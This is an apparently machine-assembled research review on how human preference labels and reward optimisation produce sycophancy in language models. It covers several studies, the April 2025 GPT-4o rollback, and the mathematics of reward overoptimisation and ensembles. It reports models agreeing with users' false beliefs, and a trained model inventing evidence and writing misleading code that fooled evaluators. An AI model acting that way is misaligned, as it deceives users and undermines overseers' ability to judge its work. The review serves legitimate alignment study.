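Sharma and colleagues started with 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more concise or closer to the user's beliefs. A feature φ was +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were similar. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

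P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score gap calculated from named features. Each weight, α, measures how much a feature changes the odds when the other features are equal. The regression was Bayesian, starting from the assumption that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then updating the estimates with the data.

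The regression on 23 features predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, nearly the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, which predicted about 72%. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A change from 50% to 56% corresponds to a regression weight of 0.24.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was one of the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or hid one of the other features, although an authoritative tone sometimes came first. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful answers, so when the user was wrong, the two features would favor different answers.

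The agreement feature is broader than sycophancy. It combines GPT-4's answers to two questions, one about what the user stated and one about what the user implied. Both questions cover preferences as well as beliefs, so an answer that respects a user's wish for a cheap holiday would count as matching. The regression also gives agreement the same weight whether the user is right or wrong. Controlling for truthfulness helps, because it shows that agreement was favored between answers that GPT-4 considered equally truthful. But that effect could come entirely from pairs where the user had no false belief. Testing this would have required a separate weight for agreement with false claims.

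### Persuasive false answers

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared replies that agreed with the user persuasively, replies that corrected the user and explained why, and replies that only said something like "I don't think that's right."

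The reward model used to train Claude 2, which Anthropic calls a preference model, scored the persuasive false reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. The false reply was a full paragraph and the correction a single sentence, so this result is weak evidence about how truthfulness affects the score. The explained correction is a better comparison. The reward model usually scored it above the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time.

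Five crowdworkers compared each false reply with a correction that included an explanation, giving 1,330 judgements in all. They couldn't look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The reward model also sometimes preferred the false reply, and did so more often on the harder misconceptions.

The researchers made the test deliberately difficult. They told a language model to deceive people subtly, drew 4,096 replies for each misconception and kept the one that another Anthropic reward model scored highest. They didn't select the corrections this way. The crowdworkers' choices therefore show how people judge unusually persuasive falsehoods, of the kind a capable sycophantic model might produce, but not how often ordinary annotators reward agreement.

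The hardest cases are also less certain because difficulty was measured as the probability that Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true. The researchers acknowledge that some of the statements may in fact be true. Those statements would probably end up in the hardest group, and choosing the "sycophantic" reply to them would be correct.

### Selecting and training with the Claude 2 reward model

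The researchers then used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-N selection, choosing from up to 32 answers by an earlier Claude model. Choosing from more answers reduced two forms of sycophancy: giving wrong answers that match the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The researchers also ran the same reward model with a short exchange added before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Answers chosen this way were consistently less sycophantic. The reward model could evidently identify many sycophantic answers, but penalised them too little without the request.

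A harder version of the test used a model instructed to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers from it for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have chosen a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time.

Results from reinforcement learning were mixed too. During Claude 2's training, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to users' tastes and repeated their mistakes about poems. In a separate run with a different reward model, tailored feedback and wrong answers that matched the user's belief increased, but repeated mistakes showed no clear trend. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributed. They also reasoned that if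 the reward had strongly discouraged sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it. Neither run was repeated with the preference for agreement removed from the labels, so the results can't show how much of the increase came from annotators. The Claude 2 reward model had also learned from AI judgements of harmlessness, not only from human judgements of helpfulness.

### Sorting the labels by whether the user was right

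Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated inappropriate agreement from other agreement, which the regression had not done. They used three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries choose among four answers. They kept the 41,783 conversations in which the user makes a claim. A language model labelled each claim with terms such as valid, invalid, unsupported and contested, then rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. An answer counted as inappropriate agreement if it did not challenge a claim that needed correction.

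Annotators preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. In HH-RLHF, they chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That gap of 10.6 points compares with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF. Sharma and colleagues had found an effect of up to 6 points above an even chance in the same dataset, after adjusting for other features, so the two papers roughly agree on the size of the effect.

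Researchers disagree about what the preference for agreement means. It was often largest where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims, the results varied by dataset and topic. When the user was mistaken in a moral judgement or about another person, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, Chatbot Arena voters slightly preferred the answer that challenged it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the labels favour agreement in particular situations rather than reflecting a general taste for flattery.

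For inappropriate agreement alone, they report gaps of 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps look negligible partly because most pairs are ties, in which both answers agree inappropriately or neither does. A reward model learns how to score the feature only from pairs where the answers differ on it, as the mixed-pair result in the previous section shows. The last column of the table gives how often the inappropriate answer won among those pairs.

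| Dataset | Only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately | Only the rejected answer did | Inappropriate answer won, when the two differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8.8% | 6.4% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 10.9% | 8.8% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 6.6% | 6.5% | 50% |

If every mixed pair in HH-RLHF had a 58% split in favour of inappropriate agreement, a reward model that fitted the labels would score such agreement about 0.3 higher than its absence. The difference is modest, but it should be negative. The paper's figures for the first two datasets therefore support the claim that human labels favour some unwarranted agreement, although the paper emphasises that the signal is weak. Community Alignment shows that not all human preference data favours such agreement.

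In the same labels, preferred answers were also less likely to challenge a user who was right. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena pairs, only the rejected answer challenged a correct user, while in 2.2% only the preferred answer did. A developer who removed every preference for agreement would also remove this useful one.

These figures depend on the language model that did the grading. It matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test examples. It flagged 155 answers for inappropriate agreement, and the human majority rejected 24 of those flags, which account for all the disagreements. Two other language models agreed with it only moderately on which answers to flag, though they found the same direction of preference in all three datasets. The agreeing answers may also have won for other reasons, such as being better written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues inferred the 0.3 from the labels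 and didn't train a reward model on them to measure it.

### Sycophancy from AI judges and user profiles

Two further experiments in the same paper show that sycophancy can grow without human labels. In the first, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on grades from an AI judge that followed the instructions. For comparison, they also trained it with instructions favouring the opposite of each value.

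After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first kind of instruction and 36.9% with the second. It was higher with the first kind for all 20 values, but the researchers had picked those values because they expected them to encourage agreement. With 20 values chosen at random, it was higher for some and lower for others. The experiment shows that a developer's description of a good answer can introduce the error, but not how often this happens in practice.

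In the second experiment, the researchers left the models' training unchanged and put a short profile of an invented user in front of a message containing a doubtful claim. When the profile matched the message's supposed author, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 47.9%. Developers can evidently train models that show little of this behaviour, at least on this test, despite any pressure from preference data. The invented users stated their preferences more clearly than most real users do, so the increases are probably larger than they would be in ordinary use.

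### Comparing stages of training

If preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, a model should become much more sycophantic during that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. All three families went through pretraining, which produces the base model, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and then preference training. Two families then had a last round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while the third family's final model was made by merging two earlier versions.

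The researchers used three tests. The first challenged the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions and measured how often it switched to a wrong one. In the second, a user described their views and then asked the model to choose between two opinions, so a model with no tendency to agree with the user would score 50%. The third scored replies to requests for personal advice on whether they validated the user's feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing.

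| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Matching opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
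| Affirming users in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest increases on the advice test, 27 to 35 points, came during SFT. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's score rose more in its final stage, by 11.7 points, than in either of the two before it. These results are good evidence that models can become sycophantic without preference training.

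Yang and colleagues summarise the table by noting that, after SFT, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy scores they reached after preference training. This understates what preference training can do, because the base models already scored high. Tülu 3's base model, before any instruction training, had 78% of the score on opinions that the model reached after preference training. Tülu 3 gained 19.9 points over the two stages, 12.7 from SFT and 7.2, or more than a third, from preference training.

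The researchers also compared a model's internal activity when it gave the answer that agreed with a user and when it gave the other answer, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Adding more of this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 noticeably more sycophantic, but barely changed OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each training dataset activated the direction. SFT and preference data activated it to a broadly similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples, and the four datasets that activated it most in each model family were all SFT data.

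The volume of data is a poor guide to its influence here. SFT teaches a model to imitate its examples, so their average content matters, while preference training teaches it to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, so the difference within each pair matters more. In all three families, the chosen answers were further along the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, which suggests that the preference data favoured sycophancy.

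A small increase during preference training in the paper is also weak evidence about a reward model trained on human choices. All three families used DPO (direct preference optimisation) or a related method, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The preferences needn't come from people, either. The developers of Tülu 3, Lambert among them, had GPT-4o rate the answers they used to build their pairs.

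Human preferences could also have reached the models earlier, through the SFT data, because more advanced language models already trained on preferences wrote a sizeable part of it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. As a first check, they scored SHP, the dataset of Reddit votes, and found less of the sycophancy direction in it than in either kind of training data. But Reddit voters aren't paid annotators, and the check doesn't test whether annotators' preferences passed through an advanced model's answers into a smaller model's training data.

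The paper contradicts the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, at least for these three small models. It is consistent with Sharma and colleagues, who said that human preferences were likely part of the cause and that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning. To measure how much human preferences contribute, researchers could train two copies of one fine-tuned model, one on the original human labels and the other after rebalancing the pairs in which one answer agrees with a false claim. None of the three papers includes this experiment.

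### When the labeller wrote the prompt

People may find agreement more attractive when the belief is their own. The crowdworkers who judged the persuasive false replies were reading a stranger's misconception, and Sharma and colleagues expected them to judge more reliably than a user who believed it. If so, labels from the people who wrote the prompts would contain a larger error than labels from independent annotators. This is still a conjecture, because none of these studies had both groups judge the same answers.

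The most relevant evidence comes from personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that chatbots endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when the actions are unsafe or unethical, and that users can prefer and trust this advice. In one experiment, participants discussed real conflicts from their own lives, so they had a personal interest in hearing that they were right. The result shows that users' approval can reward sycophancy, but testing the conjecture would also require strangers' ratings of the same replies.

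*ELEPHANT*, a second paper by Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), introduced the advice test used above and also examined existing preference data. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, it found that excessive validation of users was more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets, but the differences were small.

The sorted labels fit the conjecture only in part. Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, and showed the strongest preference for agreement with mistaken moral claims. Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies in their own conversations, but their preference for agreement with such claims was much weaker. One possible reason is that they were paid to hold the conversations and may not have believed what they typed. If so, the preference depends on whether the labeller believes the claim or has something at stake, rather than on who wrote it.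 The datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and answers, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

An experiment could separate them. Researchers would ask people to write about a factual belief they hold, keep the beliefs that turn out to be false, and produce two replies of similar length and quality, one agreeing and one correcting. Four groups would then choose between the replies:

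- the person who wrote the prompt
- strangers who hold the same belief
- strangers who don't hold it
- strangers who don't hold it but are told to answer as if they had written the prompt

If the prompt writers chose agreement more often than strangers with the same belief, writing the prompt would itself affect the choice. If those two groups chose alike but differed from the third group, belief would explain the effect. The fourth group would show whether annotators asked to imagine themselves as the user reproduce the user's bias. Each writer should also judge other people's prompts, so that differences between the groups don't just reflect differences between the people in them.

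Even a moderate difference could change which reply the reward model scores higher. If writers chose the agreeing reply 60% of the time and strangers 45%, a reward model fitted to the writers' labels would score that reply 0.41 higher than the correction, while one fitted to the strangers' labels would score it 0.20 lower. The experiment would need to be fairly large, because an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 55% requires about 1,500 independent labels from each group.

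### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product involved feedback from users. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

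The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers.

Unlike paid annotators, users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually wrote the prompt and may hold the belief at issue. They judge one answer without seeing an alternative, follow no instructions about accuracy, and choose whether to respond. OpenAI's account therefore supports the claim that users' approval can push a model towards sycophancy, but it isn't evidence that paid annotators' preferences do the same. If anything, it suggests that the company's other rewards were limiting sycophancy, though OpenAI didn't say how much of its main signal came from paid annotators.

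A new signal can have this effect even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing answer 0.5 lower than a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 higher. If developers add the thumbs signal at a quarter of its strength, the agreeing answer still scores 0.3 lower overall. At three quarters, it scores 0.1 higher.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the problem. The new model did well in offline tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release decisions did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model. The trials shared a weakness with the thumbs signal because both relied on users' approval. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and OpenAI has the best access to the evidence, but it did not publish a comparison of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal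 that would show the signal's effect.

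## What optimisation does to an error already in the reward

Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common. If the reward model overrates a feature such as a confident tone, a policy trained on its scores will usually show that feature more often than the starting model did. The size of the increase depends on how strongly developers optimise the policy, and strong optimisation can make a feature that the labels only modestly favour appear in nearly every answer.

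### From a reward gap to a habit

For a given reward model and optimisation strength β, the best possible policy under a KL penalty is

π(answer) = π₀(answer) × exp(β × r(answer)) / Z

where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving the answer and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Algorithms such as PPO approximate this policy.

Suppose half of the starting model's answers to a prompt are confident and half are cautious. The confident ones always score 0.62 higher, which is the gap a reward model learns when 65% of annotators choose them. Training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.62β). At β = 1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.86 and the confident share rises from 50% to 65%. At β = 5, the factor is about 22 and the share rises to 96%. The table also includes two starting models that are rarely confident.

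| Confident answers before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 78% | 96% | over 99% |
| 10% | 17% | 28% | 71% | 98% |
| 1% | 2% | 3% | 18% | 83% |

In the first row, the policy at β = 1 gives a confident answer exactly as often as annotators prefer one. At β = 5 it gives a cautious answer only 4% of the time, although 35% of annotators preferred one. The reward model in this example predicts the annotators' preferences perfectly, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the optimisation.

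Values of β aren't comparable between reward models, because doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. Label noise shrinks the gaps between scores, so it weakens the push towards high-scoring answers at any given β. A developer who raises β to compensate strengthens the push towards better answers, but also towards whatever the annotators wrongly prefer.

### The covariance result

Shapira and colleagues derive a general formula for how optimisation changes the frequency of a feature. Let g be 1 for answers that have the feature and 0 for the rest. Then

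change in the feature's share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if answers with the feature tend to have larger values of exp(βr), the weight that training gives them. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the feature's starting share, m₁ is the average weight of answers with the feature, and m₀ is the average weight of answers without it. In the example at β = 1, if cautious answers score 0, this is 0.25 × (1.86 − 1)/1.43, or 15 percentage points.

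The term p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model shows the feature half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes. This protection weakens as β grows, as the last row of the table shows.

When β is small, exp(βr) is roughly 1 + βr, and the change is about β × p(1 − p) × the reward gap, so the sign of the gap determines whether the feature becomes more or less common. At larger values of β, the sign of the average gap can give the wrong direction. In the earlier example of ten confident answers, nine scored higher than the cautious answer, but the one that recommended a dangerous dose scored so low that the average gap was −0.09. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are the cautious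 one and the rest are divided evenly among the ten. At β = 1, the confident share rises to 57%, because training nearly eliminates the dangerous answer and makes the other nine more common.

A few very high scores can have a similar effect. If 95% of agreeing replies score 0.5 below a correction and 5% score 2 above it, agreeing replies score 0.375 lower on average. Starting from an even split between agreeing replies and corrections, the share that agree falls to 49% at β = 1, then rises to about 75% at β = 2 as the rare high-scoring replies come to make up most of the output.

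Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but one that depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score has no effect. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The change in a feature's share is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)). With N = 8, U^(N−1) is 0.93 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.008 for one at the 50th, so the outcome depends almost entirely on which features are common among the top-scoring answers.

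### How often agreement outscores correction

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions where a user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with instructions to endorse the user's mistake and 64 with instructions to correct it, then scored them with open reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across question sets and slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer.

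The researchers then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what optimisation does. They sorted prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher, and ran best-of-N selection with an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often where correction did. They had measured the gaps on replies from a different language model, so the gaps reflected more than one model's style.

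So selection made answers less sycophantic on most prompts. This helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that choosing from more answers with the Claude 2 reward model reduced some forms of sycophancy. The overall effect depends on how often each kind of prompt occurs and how far the policy moves on each. In Shapira and colleagues' test, the model was more sycophantic across all the prompts after PPO training than before it.

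The replies the models wrote on instruction may differ in more than agreement, for example in length or polish, and this may account for part of the measured gap. The experiment also takes the reward models as given, so it doesn't show whether their preference for agreement came from annotators.

### When the policy learns to convince people

Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that optimisation exploits weaknesses in human judgement, because they had people judge answers the model gave before and after training on the reading and programming tasks described earlier.

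For the reading task, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They trained it with PPO against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 answers with arguments, which people had judged without a time limit. The general one was trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B to pass the two simplest tests for each problem.

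The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, and ten students experienced in Python. They had the same limits of three minutes per question and ten minutes per program. They judged answers to 250 questions for each task without knowing which version of the model had written them. The researchers had removed candidates who did badly in training, including some who simply accepted the model's arguments.

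| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Incorrect answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate, in the last row, rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward, 23.5 with the general one and 18.3 in programming. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the number of mistakes can't explain the rise.

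After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than a coin flip would. Their approval rate rose by 6 points and their error rate by 15.6. If the share of correct answers stayed level, evaluators must have wrongly rejected about 5 more answers in every 100. In that setting, training seems to have made good arguments less convincing as well as making bad ones more convincing.

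The evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people. The statistical evidence for programming is weaker because there were only ten students.

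The trained reading model became better at inventing evidence. The starting model also made up quotations, but they were often irrelevant to its answer, while the trained model's quotations supported its answer. In one case the trained model invented economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also argued more consistently. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to notice.

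The trained programming model wrote code with fewer functions and more complicated control flow, so students had to rely on running tests. Its incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas the starting model's usually failed the first. In one pair of incorrect programs, the trained model's passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the starting model's passed 58.3% of the full set.

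### Training on the true reward

Reinforcement learning might make answers more convincing whatever the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward and collected judgements on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate grew much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

The reading model trained this way received no reward for its arguments, so the arguments didn't become more persuasive, and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the facts better. The comparison is good evidence that the imperfect reward caused most of the increase in misleading answers.

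It doesn't fully establish where the imperfection came from. If the policy had exploited only errors that the reward model added, the policy's reward score would have risen while human approval stayed flat or fell. Approval rose, so the policy must have exploited weaknesses that people share with the reward. But the evaluators weren't the people who labelled the training data, and the task-specific labels came from people under no time pressure. The programming result used a hand-built reward, so it shows what happens when a reward repeats a human shortcut, but not that a reward model would have learned the shortcut from labels.

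Both models had only 7 billion parameters and are now old. A stronger model would solve more of these problems and make fewer mistakes, but those might be harder to spot. The researchers also tried to detect incorrect programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model in this study.

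### Overoptimisation against a simulated judge

Many experiments on reward optimisation replace people with a large "gold" reward model. It labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model learns from the labels, and the gold model then grades the answers that score highly on the proxy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). As the policy moved away from the starting model, the gold score rose and then stalled or fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

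The gold model both sets the target and produces the labels, so P* and P-human are equal by construction. The human-level error is therefore zero, and all the error is model-level. The design is cheap and gives exact measurements, but it can't reproduce what happened to Wen and colleagues' evaluators, because it has no equivalent of a labelling mistake that the grader shares.

The covariance result explains why the gold score can rise and then fall. The policy at any point in training can be treated as a new starting point, so the next small push changes the gold score in proportion to the covariance between the gold and proxy scores among the policy's current answers. At first, answers that score higher on the proxy are usually better. Once the policy writes mostly high-scoring answers, the remaining differences in proxy score may come mainly from the proxy's mistakes. The gold score stops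 rising when the covariance reaches zero, and falls if it becomes negative.

The early rise is roughly proportional to √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Optimising that reward with strength β raises the average by βσ² and gives a KL divergence of β²σ²/2, so the gain is σ√(2K). With σ = 1, increasing the divergence from 2 to 8 doubles the gain from 2 to 4.

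### How much data the push can bear

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extend this work to the number of labels. They model each answer's gold reward as an independent draw from a bell curve, and ask how much a policy can gain from M comparisons. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where q is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The gain grows with K until K reaches roughly log(qM), after which the labels don't contain enough information to support more. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the policy's KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Ten times as many labels raise the recommended divergence by only about 2.3.

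To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that each proxy reached roughly followed √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence against rapid growth than for the exact formula. Under √(log M), gains from data come slowly, because multiplying M by 500, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

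They also repeated the experiment with noisy labels. The simulated annotator chose each answer with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model, rather than always choosing the one with the higher gold score, and this changed 33.6% of the labels. The trend persisted with a slightly looser fit, 95.1% for the smallest proxy under best-of-N selection.

This is encouraging evidence about label noise, but it comes from an easy case. The added errors were independent and most common on close pairs, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The test didn't include a feature that pushes many labels the same way. If annotators share such an error, the recommendation could make it worse. With more labels, the proxy would copy the annotators more closely, so the developer would choose a larger β and let the policy move further, which would amplify the annotators' shared preference. Aouad and colleagues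 leave tests with human preferences and with full policy training to future work.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Some reward errors don't make the policy worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* studies policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, and asks which answers become more likely as training proceeds. In its simplest setting, with one prompt and answers that don't influence each other, an answer's log-weight (the number that the model converts into a probability) changes at the rate

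probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

This identifies two kinds of harmless error. If the reward model misjudges an answer but still scores it below the policy's average, training makes that answer less likely anyway, which does no harm unless the answer was the best one. If an answer is very unlikely to begin with, a wrong score for it barely affects training. This protection lasts for a limited amount of training. The table of confident answers also suggests this, since a habit that begins at 1% is still rare at β = 2 but dominant at β = 10.

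An error can also help. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's log-weight grows at 0.01 × 1.62, or about 0.016, while the mediocre answer's grows at 0.2 × 1.42, or about 0.28. The policy moves quickly towards the mediocre answer and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy starts moving towards the best one straight away. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough.

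The proof omits the KL penalty and assumes a much simpler model than a neural network. It also concerns how quickly training reaches a good answer, while the covariance formula describes the final result of training to completion with a penalty, and an error can speed up training without improving that result.

A similar effect appeared in an experiment with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two writing constraints at once. When each constraint earned half a point, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. When only answers that satisfied both earned a reward, it could learn both. But partial credit also worked well in some cases, particularly when the model initially satisfied the two constraints about equally often.

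The paper also adjusts ranking accuracy to ignore mistakes that are probably harmless. A wrong ranking no longer counts against the reward model if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Across four small language models and 13 reward models, this version usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The test used another reward model in place of the true target, so it can't show which human errors are harmless.

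Annotators' shared preference for confident wrong answers is unlikely to be an error that helps training. It raises the scores of answers the model already gives fairly often, and optimisation is most likely to reinforce answers that are both common and scored too highly. Scoring bland but acceptable replies too harshly might help, by keeping the model from converging on them.

### A stronger KL penalty

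A stronger KL penalty, meaning a smaller β, limits every change that optimisation makes. This helps against added errors, because the policy stays closer to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. The drawback with an inherited error is that the penalty limits good changes as well as bad ones.

Suppose half of the starting model's answers are correct and half are confident, and the two features are unrelated. Correctness adds 1 to the score and confidence adds 0.62.

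| β | Correct answers | Confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56% | 54% |
| 1 | 73% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |

No value of β makes the policy much more correct without also making it more confident. A developer can use β to choose how far the policy moves in this direction, but needs a different reward to increase correctness much without increasing confidence.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and averages the results. If one model overrates an answer by mistake, the others may not. The benefit depends on how far their errors overlap. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula: if J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is worth

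J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent models. With ρ = 0.65, five models are worth about 1.4, and no number of models is worth more than 1.54. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four real models were worth about 1.5.

Developers sometimes treat disagreement within an ensemble of reward models as a warning that an answer's score is unreliable. This can reveal errors that differ between models, but not an error that they all make. Suppose five reward models each wrongly add 0.62 to the scores of confident answers. Models without this error would give the same scores if confidence really made answers 0.62 better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation using only the models' scores can detect an error they all share. To find such an error, a developer needs an outside check, such as a test of correctness.

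Reward models trained on the same preference labels all tend to inherit the annotators' shared mistakes, so averaging over more models can cancel out only the errors that each model introduces on its own.

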